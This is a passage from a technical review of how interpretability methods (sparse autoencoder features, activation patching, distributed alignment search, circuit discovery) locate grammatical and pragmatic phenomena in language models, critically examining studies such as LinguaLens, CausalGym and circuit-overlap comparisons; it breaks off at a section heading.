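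To score a match, let p₁ be the share of sentences with the phenomenon in which the SAE feature is active, and p₀ the share without it. The measures are

average effect = p₁ − p₀

probability of sufficiency (PS) = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

probability of necessity (PN) = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

feature representation confidence (FRC) = 2 × PS × PN / (PS + PN)

Sufficiency is how often adding the phenomenon switches on an SAE feature that would otherwise be off, and necessity is how often removing the phenomenon switches off a feature that was on. FRC is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low.

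If an SAE feature is active in 40 of 50 sentences with a phenomenon and in 2 of 50 without it, p₁ is 0.80 and p₀ is 0.04. The average effect is 0.76, sufficiency is 0.76 / 0.96 = 0.79, and necessity is 0.76 / 0.80 = 0.95. The FRC is 0.86. The SAE feature is rarely active in sentences without the phenomenon, but it is inactive in a fifth of the sentences with it.

The earlier version gives one representative SAE feature for each of its phenomena. The FRC values are percentages.

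| Level | Phenomena, with the layer of the SAE feature | FRC |
|---|---|---|
| Phonetics and phonology | Sibilants (7), vowels (7), stress (9) | 100 |
| Morphology | Past tense (8), agentive suffix as in "journalist" (12), plural nouns (12) | 96.9–100 |
| Syntax | Intransitive verbs (17), transitive verbs (17), linking verbs (18), genitive (20), inversion (21) | 92.4–100 |
| Semantics | Causality (22), contrast (24), progression (25), metaphor (26), simile (26) | 81.6–100 |
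| Pragmatics | Discourse markers (27), politeness (31) | 92.5–98.1 |

Metaphor has the lowest score, and its SAE feature misses almost a third of the sentences. Jing and colleagues suggest that the model uses a more complex mechanism for metaphor. Another explanation is that metaphors have no typical cue word, whereas many similes contain "like" and many polite requests contain "please". An SAE feature that only recognised "please" could score well on politeness without representing politeness itself.

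The scores also depend on the threshold for counting an SAE feature as active. In the earlier version, Jing and colleagues ignored activations below a fifth of the maximum when they calculated necessity. For example, the simile feature reached 3.288 on "like" in "Her eyes sparkled like stars in the night sky" and 0.557 on "like" in "He looks like his father", and they treated the second value as inactive. Ignoring weak activations is reasonable if they don't affect the model, but Jing and colleagues didn't test that. The threshold can only raise the necessity score.

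The published formulas may not have produced these scores. Apart from rounding, all the PS and PN values in the earlier version are multiples of 1.25%, as proportions of 80 sentences would be, and the formulas would rarely produce only such values. The scores may instead be p₁ and 1 − p₀, which are usually close to PS and PN when an SAE feature separates the sentences well.

High scores are easier to get when searching through millions of SAE features, especially if the same sentences are used to select a feature and to score it. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the SAE feature changes what the model writes, which is the main causal question. The "causal" element in FRC is an intervention on the sentence, which shows that a change in the text changes the SAE feature.

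### From word forms to pragmatics

The published version divides the 32 layers into four stages, but its overview figure and one of its tables place the boundaries at different layers. The examples in the earlier version also follow a sequence through the layers, with morphology in layers 8 to 12, syntax in 17 to 21, semantics in 22 to 26, and pragmatics in 27 and 31.

The evidence is less tidy than this sequence, because the order depends on which SAE feature represents each phenomenon, and a phenomenon can have matching features in several layers. The representative feature for politeness is in layer 31, but Jing and colleagues also found four closely related features in layer 26, the same layer where they found four for simile.

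To follow a phenomenon through the model, they applied the SAE from one layer to the hidden states of the others. Most of the selected features were active across many layers, and their activation rose, levelled off and then fell. The features that were inactive in the early layers were mostly semantic, and those inactive in the late layers were mostly syntactic. This supports a gradual shift from syntax to meaning, with a long overlap. But an SAE trained on one layer may describe another layer poorly, so an inactive feature is weak evidence that the layer plays no part in the phenomenon.

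Individual examples show the same shift. In a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, the pronoun activated the SAE feature for its antecedent, "apple", at layer 15 but not at layer 6. In a metaphor that calls the sun a fire without naming it, the SAE feature for "sun" became active at layer 15. But each case is only one example. There is also doubt about the metaphor feature, because in the examples from the earlier version it responds to "like" and "as … as", which signal similes.

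Kryvosheieva and colleagues found a different order, with agreement mostly in the final layers and island effects in the initial ones. Their method detects reactions to errors, whereas LinguaLens detects the presence of a phenomenon at any token. Where researchers locate syntax in a model depends on which of these they measure.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched the layers of a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, for SAE features that are active predominantly in one of 15 languages. They found 540 among about two million, most of them in the middle and late layers. A language model then described each feature from the texts that activated it. The descriptions concern word endings, function words and punctuation in the early layers, phrases and clauses in the middle layers, and discourse patterns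 and conversational flow in the deepest layers.

This order, like the one in LinguaLens, places word forms early and pragmatics late. But the search by Andrylie and colleagues kept only SAE features active in more than 10% of a language's tokens and at least 98% of its examples. An SAE feature for passives or similes would be active far too rarely to qualify. The descriptions are also imperfect. When another language model used them to predict whether an SAE feature would be active, its median accuracy was about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

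### Overlap between Chinese and English

In LinguaLens, Chinese and English share more SAE features for semantics and pragmatics than for syntax. This is plausible because both languages can express a cause or soften a request, while their sentence structures differ in many ways. Connectives such as "because" also have direct translations, so a feature that responds to the meaning of such a word would count as shared.

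The comparison between levels is not entirely clear because most of the Chinese entries belong to more than one level. Assigning the passive to semantics instead of syntax, for example, could change the averages for both.

The search procedure can also affect the result. In the earlier version, Jing and colleagues noticed that many SAE features responded in only one language, which they considered undesirable, so they mixed equal numbers of English and Chinese sentences to find features that responded in both. This favours shared features, so a fair measure of overlap requires a separate search in each language.

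Andrylie and colleagues found that SAE features shared by 9 to 15 languages are concentrated in the early to middle layers, and those shared by two to eight languages in the middle to late layers. If the semantic and pragmatic features that Chinese and English share are indeed in late layers, they may be among those shared by two to eight languages. They could also be active in many more languages, which comparing only two can't show.

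### Testing whether the SAE features affect the output

To test for causal effects rather than just correlation, Jing and colleagues set an SAE feature either to 10, which they call enhancement, or to zero while the model generated text. GPT-4o then compared the result with text from a run without the intervention and judged which showed the phenomenon more prominently. As a control, the researchers did the same with randomly selected SAE features from the same layer.

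The table gives the success rates in percent. An enhancement succeeds if the phenomenon becomes more prominent, and an ablation if it becomes less prominent.

| Phenomenon | Enhancement, selected / random | Ablation, selected / random | FIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12 / 4 | 48 / 44 | 8.3 |
| Linking verbs | 52 / 24 | 48 / 40 | 22.9 |
| Causality | 32 / 20 | 40 / 36 | 12.0 |
| Simile | 72 / 52 | 48 / 52 | 6.9 |
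| Politeness | 60 / 32 | 44 / 20 | 46.9 |

Feature intervention confidence (FIC) combines the two experiments. For politeness, the calculation is

enhancement effect = (0.60 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.41

ablation effect = (0.44 − 0.20) / 0.44 = 0.55

FIC = 2 × 0.41 × 0.55 / (0.41 + 0.55) = 0.469, or 46.9%

The first formula divides the gain by the largest possible gain over the control, while the second divides it by the success rate itself. If Jing and colleagues had used the first formula for ablation as well as enhancement, the ablation effect would be (0.44 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.30, and the FIC for politeness would fall to about 35.

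Negative effects create a bigger problem. Ablating the simile feature succeeded less often than ablating random ones, which gives an effect of −0.083. In such cases, Jing and colleagues drop the minus sign and halve the value to avoid a score of zero when enhancement works. As a result, a more negative effect produces a higher score. If ablating random features had succeeded in 96% of the simile trials, the ablation effect would be −1, the adjusted value 0.5, and the FIC about 45, almost as high as for politeness. Reporting the two effects separately would be less misleading.

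### How strong is the causal evidence?

Enhancement succeeded more often with the selected SAE features than with random ones for all five phenomena, so the selected features probably influence the output. This doesn't show how much they contribute when the model runs normally. In the published version, their average maximum activation in ordinary text stays below 3.4, and enhancement sets them to 10. Setting activations that far above their usual level can reveal what an SAE feature can do, but Solinsky and Pakhomov's false lead in Pythia-70m showed that a model may not use this ability.

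Enhancement can also damage the text. With the past-tense feature set to 10, the model produced more past-tense verbs, but its sentences no longer made sense. GPT-4o is instructed to consider accuracy and fit with the context as well as frequency, so this damage can affect its verdict. For past tense, a program that counts verb forms would give a cleaner measure.

Ablation is the better test of whether the model normally uses these features, but its results are weak. Ablating the selected SAE features outperformed ablating random ones by 24 points for politeness, by 4 to 8 points for three other phenomena, and not at all for simile. Even for politeness, ablation made the text less polite in only 44% of the comparisons. Jing and colleagues suggest that other SAE features compensate for the ablated one.

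They tested this idea for simile and politeness by changing up to four related SAE features in layer 26 at once, with 200 enhancement and 200 ablation trials for each phenomenon. As they changed more features, ablation succeeded more often and enhancement less often. But changing random SAE features had the same effect, so the trend probably reflects damage to the text. After allowing for this, changing several related features together brought little improvement.

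The result doesn't rule out compensation by the other layers, which stayed intact. Andrylie and colleagues changed their language-specific features in all layers at once. Suppressing one language's features mainly made the model worse at predicting text in that language, with limited effects on others. A natural next step would be to run a similar test across all layers for simile.

The number of experiments is also uncertain. Jing and colleagues state that they ran 50 for each phenomenon, so each success rate should be a multiple of 2%. All 20 success rates in the table are multiples of 4%, which would be very unlikely with 50 experiments but certain with 25.

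The number of trials matters for results of this size. With 25 trials per condition, a single text changes the result by 4 points. In Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, the 28-point difference for enhancing politeness has a p-value of about 0.09 with 25 trials per condition and about 0.01 with 50. The published appendix doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

Other details don't match either:

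- The text announces interventions on six phenomena, but the table lists five.
- It gives the number of random SAE features as 25 in one place and 50 in another.
- An appendix attributes the negative ablation effect to metaphor, but the table shows it for simile.
- The published formula gives an FIC of 7.6 for simile, not 6.9.
- The published version describes averages over three SAE features for each phenomenon, but its results are identical to those in the earlier version, which used one.

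Together, these errors make the exact numbers unreliable, though none of them shows that the SAE features have no effect. In the earlier version, the causality feature with the perfect FRC is not the one used in the intervention, so its score doesn't measure how well the feature used there recognises causality.

The sample outputs are more persuasive for politeness than for simile. When a customer asks to place an order, the unmodified model outputs "May I have your phone number?" With the SAE feature set to zero, it outputs "OK, what is your name?" In the simile example, Jing and colleagues count "It's an icy haze" as a success, although it is a metaphor.

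LinguaLens therefore has broad coverage in its search but not in its causal evidence. The table covers five of the 145 phenomena, or about 3%, in one model. LinguaLens also does not test whether enhancing politeness changes unrelated phenomena, so it is unclear whether the SAE feature is specific to politeness.

SAE features often give only weak control over a model. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) used labelled datasets to choose SAE features, much as LinguaLens does, and obtained considerably better control than earlier work reported. Prompting still worked somewhat better on the same benchmark. Prompting's advantage matters less for interpretability than for practical use, since an SAE feature can be informative about a model without being the best way to control it.

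### Grammatical properties across 23 languages

Brinkmann and colleagues examined far fewer phenomena than LinguaLens but many more languages, and tested whether their interventions had side effects. They compared Llama-3-8B, which Meta trained mainly on English, with Aya-23-8B, built to support 23 languages. They took their sentences from Universal Dependencies, a multilingual collection with words labeled for properties such as number, gender and tense.

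For each combination of property and language, they trained a probe on hidden states from the model's middle layer. They also trained an SAE on the same layer with 250 million tokens of mostly English text. To find the SAE features behind each probe's predictions, they estimated

effect ≈ slope of the probe's output × change in the SAE feature's activation

This approximates the effect of intervening on each SAE feature without a separate run for each. The final analysis used a more accurate version that takes the slope at several points.

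They kept the 32 most influential SAE features for each property and language. The overlap between languages, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct ones, reached 50%. At 50%, two languages share about 21 of their 32 features. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Overlap was similar in the two models, so a balanced mix of languages in training doesn't seem to be necessary for shared representations.

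Brinkmann and colleagues next removed the SAE features that influenced the probes in at least two languages, and the probes' average accuracy in Llama fell to 61%. Removing only the quarter of these features shared by the most languages lowered it to 64%. The probes therefore rely heavily on a small group of multilingual features. But the researchers had selected these features for their influence on the probes, so the drop doesn't show that the model itself uses them.

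In a more direct test, the researchers chose one SAE feature by hand for each property and raised or lowered it while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They then fed the translations back into the unmodified model and used the probes to check whether, for example, a present-tense sentence had become past tense. Adjusting one feature was often enough to change the intended property, though not for every property, and the other properties rarely changed.

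This is better evidence than the LinguaLens interventions because it covers side effects and uses labels that are easier to check than the prominence of a simile. But it has similar weaknesses. Brinkmann and colleagues had to tune the intervention's strength for each property and language, often to values outside the normal range, and some translations became nonsense. Some SAE features with a strong effect on a probe also had much less effect on the translations.

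The SAE features didn't separate all the properties cleanly either. On average, two properties shared 13.9% of their multilingual SAE features, but masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6%. Many languages express these two together, as in the French masculine singular pronoun "il", so an SAE trained on such text may not learn a separate feature for each.

### Attempts to extend the search

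No direct replication of LinguaLens seems to have appeared. The closest extension is *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026), which searches for SAE features that respond to violations across all of BLiMP. It covers GPT-2 small, three versions of Google's Gemma-3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, all with at most nine billion parameters.

The study tunes its settings on 80% of the sentence pairs and keeps the other 20% for testing, so an SAE feature that fits only the sentences used in the search should do worse in the test. But the split doesn't remove the effect of BLiMP's templates.

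It also fills a gap in LinguaLens by using several model families, but it covers a narrower range of phenomena. BLiMP doesn't test metaphor or politeness, for example. An SAE feature that responds to violations of subject-verb agreement may also be inactive in correct sentences, in which case it can't explain how the model produces the right verb. Replicating LinguaLens would require running its sentence pairs through another model with separately trained SAEs and testing interventions on many more than five phenomena.

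## Comparing circuits and interventions across tasks

LinguaLens intervened only after a broad search, but other studies start with an intervention and repeat it on many tasks, either to compare methods or to test whether two phenomena depend on the same parts of a model.

### Activation patching on one agreement pair

Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run of a model with the corresponding value from a run on a contrasting sentence. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses the pair "The keys on the cabinet", which takes "are", and "The key on the cabinet", which takes "is". If an attention head carries the subject's grammatical number to "cabinet", inserting its output from the singular run into the plural run should make the model more likely to predict "is".

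Suppose P(are) − P(is) is 0.4 for the plural sentence and −0.4 for the singular one, and replacing one attention head's output in the plural sentence with its output from the singular one lowers the difference from 0.4 to 0.2. The head then accounts for a quarter of the 0.8 gap. Repeating this for every component and word shows where in the model the subject's number matters. The shares need not add up to 100%, because some components duplicate each other and others work only in combination.

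Patching needs no training, and it avoids much of the trouble with setting units to zero because the inserted value comes from a real, nearly identical sentence. But it reveals only components whose values differ between the two sentences. If a component is necessary but has the same value for "key" and "keys", patching it changes nothing.

### How CausalGym turns test items into interventions

*CausalGym* applies such swaps to 29 English tasks, including agreement, negative polarity items, filler-gap dependencies and garden-path sentences such as "While the students dressed the comedian was …". Arora, Jurafsky and Potts built 28 of the tasks from the 33 original SyntaxGym test suites. They dropped suites that gave no grammatical pairs and merged six suites on reflexives into three. The remaining task, on pronoun gender, is new.

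CausalGym treats the two grammatical versions of an item as a mapping from input to output:

The author near the senators → is

The authors near the senators → are

An intervention succeeds if the model reads the first input but continues as if it had read the second. The score is

effect = log [ P(is) / P(are) before × P(are) / P(is) after ]

If "is" was four times as likely as "are" before the intervention and "are" is twice as likely as "is" afterwards, the effect is log 8, or about 2.1. An intervention that changes nothing scores 0.

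### Learning a direction to swap

Patching a whole hidden state transfers every difference between the two sentences at that point. To isolate one property, CausalGym changes the hidden state along a single direction:

new state = b + (s · a − b · a) a

Here b is the hidden state in the current sentence, s is the hidden state in the contrasting sentence, and a is a direction of length 1. In an example with two units, a = (0.6, 0.8), b = (1, 1) and s = (3, 2). Along a, b has the value 1.4 and s has the value 3.4. The intervention adds the difference of 2.0 to b along a, so the new state is (2.2, 2.6). This state matches s along a, with the value 3.4, and still matches b at right angles to a.

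Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts with a random direction *a* and, keeping the model's weights fixed, adjusts it until the swap makes the word that fits the contrasting sentence as likely as possible. Arora and colleagues trained a separate direction for each task, layer and part of the sentence, with 400 examples per task, and tested it on 100 other examples.

The comparison covers DAS and six other ways of choosing a direction. A linear probe uses its classifier's weights as the direction, and difference-in-means uses the difference between two averages, as in mass-mean probing. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) adjusts this difference for how the units vary together. Principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means look for the main pattern in the hidden states without labels. The last method picks a random direction.

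A powerful method may force a model to do things it has no mechanism for. To check this, Arora and colleagues replaced the expected words with "dog" and "give". In the gender task, for example, changing "John" to "Jane" had to turn "dog" into "give" instead of "he" into "she". As in Holmes, selectivity is the result on the real task minus the result on the control. The table shows both measures for the largest model, Pythia-6.9b, averaged over layers and tasks, using the most effective part of the sentence in each layer.

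| Method | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference-in-means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| k-means | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| PCA | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| LDA | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS has by far the largest effect, but most of its advantage disappears in the control. From 160 million parameters upwards, the probe is more selective. (Its selectivity can exceed its effect because a swap can push the arbitrary words the wrong way.)

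DAS can find a large effect even when a model fails the task. Pythia-14m, the smallest model, gets only 38% of the choices right in a task with "ever", where guessing would give 50%. Swapping the entire hidden state in this task has an effect of just 0.10, while intervening along the direction from DAS has an effect of 5.50. The swap inserts a hidden state that the model produces for another sentence, but a shift along one learned direction can create a state that never occurs in normal use. DAS even finds effects in untrained models with random weights.

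A probe is trained without the model's outputs, yet swapping along its direction in Pythia-6.9b multiplies the odds of the intended word by about 30. The model must therefore be sensitive to at least some of the information that probes read in the suites that only examine hidden states.

Applying DAS layer by layer also shows the route information takes. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the word "No" permits "any" as the next word. In Pythia-1b, the effect moves from "No" to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in the later ones. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that the effect of a plural subject also passes through "that". Such resemblances suggest a shared mechanism, but CausalGym can't confirm one because it trains and tests each direction on the same task.

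### One direction for several filler-gap constructions

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tested directions on constructions other than the ones they came from. In "I know who the man liked", the filler "who" corresponds to the missing object of "liked", and the object's empty position is the gap. After "I know that the man liked", the model should instead expect an object such as "him".

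The table shows their constructions, with the filler version before the slash. The last column shows how many times each occurs in a collection of 16,622 English web sentences.

| Construction | Example | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question with "know" | I know who / that the man liked | 308 (with next row) |
| Embedded question with "wonder" | I wonder who / if the man liked | |
| Main-clause question | Who did / Did the man like | 82 |
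| Relative clause | The boy who / and the man liked | 504 |
| Cleft | It was the boy / clear that the man liked | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who / That the man liked | 6 |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked / Actually, the man liked | 6 |

Boguraev and colleagues used DAS to learn a direction from one construction, or from all but one, and applied it unchanged to the rest. For example, a direction learned from questions should make the model expect a full stop after "It was clear that the man liked". They included two controls. The first was subject-verb agreement, which has a similar distance between the relevant words but no gap. The second contrasted transitive and intransitive verbs, which also determine whether an object or a full stop comes next, so a direction that merely promoted full stops would work there as well.

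In single-clause sentences, transfer between filler-gap constructions was significantly stronger than transfer to either control at every position. How strong it was depended on whether the filler was animate ("who") or inanimate ("what"), although this makes no difference to the structure of the sentence. The regression for Pythia-1.4b implies the following average effects, on the same scale as in CausalGym:

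| Test sentences | Swap at the filler | Swap at the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Training construction, same animacy | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| New construction, same animacy | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Training construction, different animacy | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| New construction, different animacy | 0.5 | 6.8 |

Changing "who" to "what" weakens the effect more than moving to a new construction does. At the verb, animacy still makes a significant difference, but the construction does not. The directions capture something the constructions share, mixed with information about particular fillers.

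Directions transferred less well to longer sentences. In "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", a direction from single-clause sentences worked until the first noun, lost much of its effect around "said", and recovered by "liked".

Boguraev and colleagues suggest that models develop robust mechanisms for frequent constructions and reuse them for rare ones. Pseudo-clefts fit this account, because they are rare and benefit greatly from directions learned on other constructions. But topicalization is equally rare and benefits little, and relative clauses are the most frequent construction but transfer poorly to others. They attribute both exceptions to how much these constructions differ from the rest. This is plausible, but with only six frequency counts, almost any exception could be explained this way.

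### Patching individual heads instead

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, object that two constructions could use different attention heads and still produce similar hidden states. They also doubt DAS because its results fluctuated on sentences with entirely new vocabulary, while activation patching gave consistent results on the same sentences.

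Kumon and Yanaka patched individual heads and feed-forward modules (MLPs) for the same seven constructions. In Pythia-1B, few heads had large effects at the last word, and these were largely the same across constructions, especially two heads in one middle layer and a third head two layers later. A control task about capital cities showed a different pattern. The larger Pythia models and two Gemma models also had a small group of shared heads. When they amplified the components they had found, the models did better on acceptability tests.

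The result was different for negative polarity items. Kumon and Yanaka compared eight environments that permit "any" or "ever", such as negation, questions and conditionals, and found that the important model components varied between them. They suggest that these items require a combination of syntax and meaning that differs between environments.

The study also offers some support for the idea about frequency. The effects for embedded questions had nearly reached their final level after 4,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps, while those for pseudo-clefts were still below their final level after 10,000.

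Kumon and Yanaka swapped values within each construction and compared where the effects occurred. But the same head could carry a different signal in each construction, and Boguraev and colleagues tested this possibility by moving a direction from one construction to another. Together, the two studies are therefore stronger evidence for a shared filler-gap mechanism than either is alone.

### Finding and testing a circuit

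A circuit has to be enough, at least approximately, to produce the behaviour, which a list of important heads doesn't show. Researchers represent the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and whose edges carry the output of one node into the input of a later one. The graph for GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges.

To test a circuit for agreement, the researcher runs the model on "The keys on the cabinet" but replaces the values on all edges outside the circuit with those from "The key on the cabinet". If the circuit contains everything relevant, the model should still prefer "are". The measure is

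faithfulness = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

where m is the model's normal score, m₀ its score when every edge carries values from the other sentence, and m_C its score with only the circuit intact. With m = 0.4, m₀ = −0.4 and m_C = 0.28, faithfulness is 0.68 / 0.8 = 0.85.

Choosing the edges is the difficult part. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out that activation patching needs a separate run for every combination of example and component. With 500 examples, testing each edge in GPT-2 small would take about 16 million runs.

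Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects from gradients, which measure how the score responds to small changes. For an edge from node u to node v, the estimate is

effect ≈ (u's output in the other sentence − u's normal output) · gradient of the score at v's input

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) uses two forward passes and one backward pass through the model to estimate the effect of patching each edge. The circuit consists of the edges with the largest estimates in absolute value.

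This shortcut fails where the score is locally flat. Suppose the score rises with a value z until z reaches 1 and then stays constant. If z is 3 in the normal sentence and 0 in the other, the swap lowers the score by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* introduced a variant, EAP-IG, that averages the gradient over several blends of the two inputs. With five evenly spaced points, z takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the estimated change is 0.2 × (0 − 3) = −0.6. This estimate is still inaccurate, but EAP-IG does detect the edge.

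For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they were allowed 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the input to the first MLP too low. EAP-IG found faithful circuits for the same task. On indirect object identification, however, EAP-IG with the standard score levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from edges chosen by activation patching exceeded 0.8.

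### Ten tasks in five models

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) used EAP-IG to compare grammar with other abilities. It follows Kyle Mahowald and others in distinguishing formal competence (getting the form of language right) from functional competence (using language to reason, recall facts or follow a situation). Many neuroscientists argue that one network in the human brain responds to all aspects of linguistic form and hardly at all to reasoning. A model organised in this way should have overlapping circuits for formal tasks.

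| Group | Task | Input → expected continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet → are |
| Formal | Gendered pronouns | Maria said that → she |
| Formal | Negative polarity items | The customer that the managers liked has → never |
| Formal | Category words | Roses are a type of → flower |
| Formal | Plurals of invented words | First, there was one trult. Now there are two → trults |
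| Functional | Indirect object identification | … Then Alice gave a bottle of water to → Bob |
| Functional | Entity tracking | The apple is in Box F … Box F contains the → apple |
| Functional | Coloured objects | … What color is the textbook? → orange |
| Functional | Later years | The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18 → 43 or higher |
| Functional | Capitals | France, whose capital, → Paris |

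The five models have two to eight billion parameters and come from different families. For each task, the researchers added edges until the circuit reached 85% faithfulness. The average circuit for subject-verb agreement contains 0.71% of a model's edges, and the one for coloured objects contains 3.00%.

Circuits were compared by intersection over union (IoU) and cross-task faithfulness. IoU is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Cross-task faithfulness measures how well a circuit from one task performs on another. The table gives medians.

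| Circuits from | IoU | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One task of each kind | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

The five formal tasks group together by cross-task faithfulness, but hardly by circuit overlap. A cluster analysis based on faithfulness separated them from the functional tasks, and the separation became clearer when Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with whole nodes or individual units instead of edges. At the node level, for example, the circuits for agreement and negative polarity items worked relatively well on each other's tasks and on the tasks for pronouns and invented plurals.

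A cross-task faithfulness of 0.11 means that a typical circuit for one formal task recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another. The set of formal tasks is also small and mixed, since it includes one about word meaning. The evidence supports some shared circuitry among formal tasks, but not a single grammar module.

Hanna and colleagues also found circuits for arithmetic written in symbols and for repeating random tokens. These circuits had an average IoU of 0.09 with the formal circuits, so presenting the functional tasks in English doesn't fully explain what overlap there is.

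Much of what circuits share is a chain of MLPs that runs through all layers. Every circuit includes every MLP, but Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no unit that ranked among the most responsive for all 67 BLiMP phenomena. These findings are compatible because tasks can use different units within the same MLP. Removing the edges common to all tasks cut the circuits to half their size or less but lowered the median IoU only from 0.11 to 0.10. The shared chain also can't be enough for cross-task faithfulness, because formal and functional circuits all contain it yet perform each other's tasks very poorly.

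### Why measures of sharing disagree

The IoU of two circuits is usually lower than the fraction of edges each shares with the other. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 20, each shares a fifth of its edges, but the union contains 180 edges and the IoU is 20 / 180 = 0.11. In a model with 10,000 edges, two random circuits of this size would share one edge on average, for an IoU of about 0.005, so an IoU of 0.11 is far above chance even though it is low.

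The unit study instead reports the percentage of selected units that are shared. Its 15 to 23% overlap between different kinds of agreement corresponds to an IoU of about 0.08 to 0.13. Overlap that counts as evidence of sharing in one study would therefore look like evidence of separation in the other.

IoU also penalises differences in size. If the average circuit for coloured objects contained the whole agreement circuit, their IoU would be only 0.71 / 3.00 = 0.24, even though the larger circuit would include 100% of the agreement circuit.

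*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task, such as different wordings, and found average IoUs of 0.30 to 0.66 among the top 5% of edges. An IoU of 1 is therefore an unrealistic standard for a shared mechanism. Some of the difference between circuits for different grammatical tasks could likewise come from the tasks' sentences rather than their grammar.

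The choice of component affects the measured overlap between tasks even more. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used EAP-IG to find circuits made of whole components in Gemma-2 models, and the IoUs between tasks ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Boolean logic and indirect object identification had identical circuits. At the level of individual neurons, no two tasks had an IoU above 0.19 in any model, apart from one pair from the same benchmark.

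Overlap also counts every shared edge equally. Suppose two circuits share 95 of their 100 edges, but one lacks the only edge through which the subject's number reaches the verb. Their IoU is 0.90, yet that circuit fails completely at agreement. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* reports a less extreme case. The circuit for category words and the circuit for naming a capital city's country had a node IoU of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task.

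A different problem arises when researchers compare lists of top units with the directions that probes and DAS use. In an example with 1,000 units and two phenomena, ten units differ by 1.1 between the two versions of a sentence for each phenomenon, and the other 990 differ by 0.1. The top 1% for each phenomenon is its set of ten units, and the two sets don't overlap because they contain different units.

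The difference vectors, however, are far from unrelated. Their similarity in direction, or cosine, is

dot product = 980 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 20 × 1.1 × 0.1 = 12.0

squared length of each = 990 × 0.1² + 10 × 1.1² = 22.0

cosine = 12.0 / 22.0 = 0.55

A probe fitted on the first phenomenon would respond to the second 55% as strongly as it does to the first. This is one way probes can transfer between phenomena whose top units barely overlap.

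Two phenomena can share units even when their directions are orthogonal. For example, if one changes two units by (1, 1) and the other changes them by (1, −1), the cosine between these changes is zero. Ablating the two units would affect both phenomena, but a probe or a swap along one direction would not transfer to the other.

Hanna and colleagues regard cross-task faithfulness as a valid measure of how similar two tasks' mechanisms are because edges with large effects influence it more. But a circuit can score well because it leaves out edges that work against the correct answer, and a large circuit is more likely to include edges that matter for another task. The circuit for category words, one of the larger ones, performs comparatively well on several other tasks.

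*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) controls for circuit size by giving every task a circuit with the same share of edges, either 2.5% or 5%. Because a fixed size may suit some tasks better than others, it also divides each circuit's score on a new task by the score of that task's own circuit. For example, if a circuit from another task scores 0.3 and the task's own circuit scores 0.6, the result is 0.5. Applying this correction to the ten tasks would show how much of the apparent similarity among the formal tasks depends on circuit size.

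## Writing test sentences for hundreds of phenomena and many languages

A probe, an ablation or a circuit search can cover only phenomena that someone has written test sentences for. Broad coverage therefore starts with a list of phenomena. Linguists have no agreed list, so researchers have drawn up their own, which differ in length and in what they count as a phenomenon.

### Four inventories of phenomena

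| Inventory | Size | Origin of the entries | Place of negative polarity items |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 67 phenomena in 12 categories | Grammatical rules that fit minimal pairs | A category of their own, with 7 phenomena |
| Holmes | 66 phenomena in 5 groups | Existing labelled datasets | One phenomenon |
| LinguaLens | 145 entries (99 English, 46 Chinese) on 4 levels | Textbooks | No entry |
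| Systematic review | 11 categories | Terms used in 337 studies | One category, shared with negation |

BLiMP lists rules that a sentence can break. Jing and colleagues listed forms and functions that a sentence can contain, from plural endings to tag questions. Waldis and colleagues gathered labels that a probe can predict from existing data, including readability and sentence length, although Li and Kim treat length as a nuisance that researchers must separate from grammar. Graichen and colleagues grouped terms from the literature, so their categories describe what researchers have chosen to study.

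Surprisingly, the LinguaLens list has no entry for island effects, and its only entry for negation concerns prefixes such as "un-". Simile and causality, two of the five phenomena in the LinguaLens intervention experiments, appear only in the Chinese half. The English half has 99 entries, but they are not all independent tests, since the past tense, the irregular past tense and reference to past time each have their own entry.

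### Where "any" and "ever" belong

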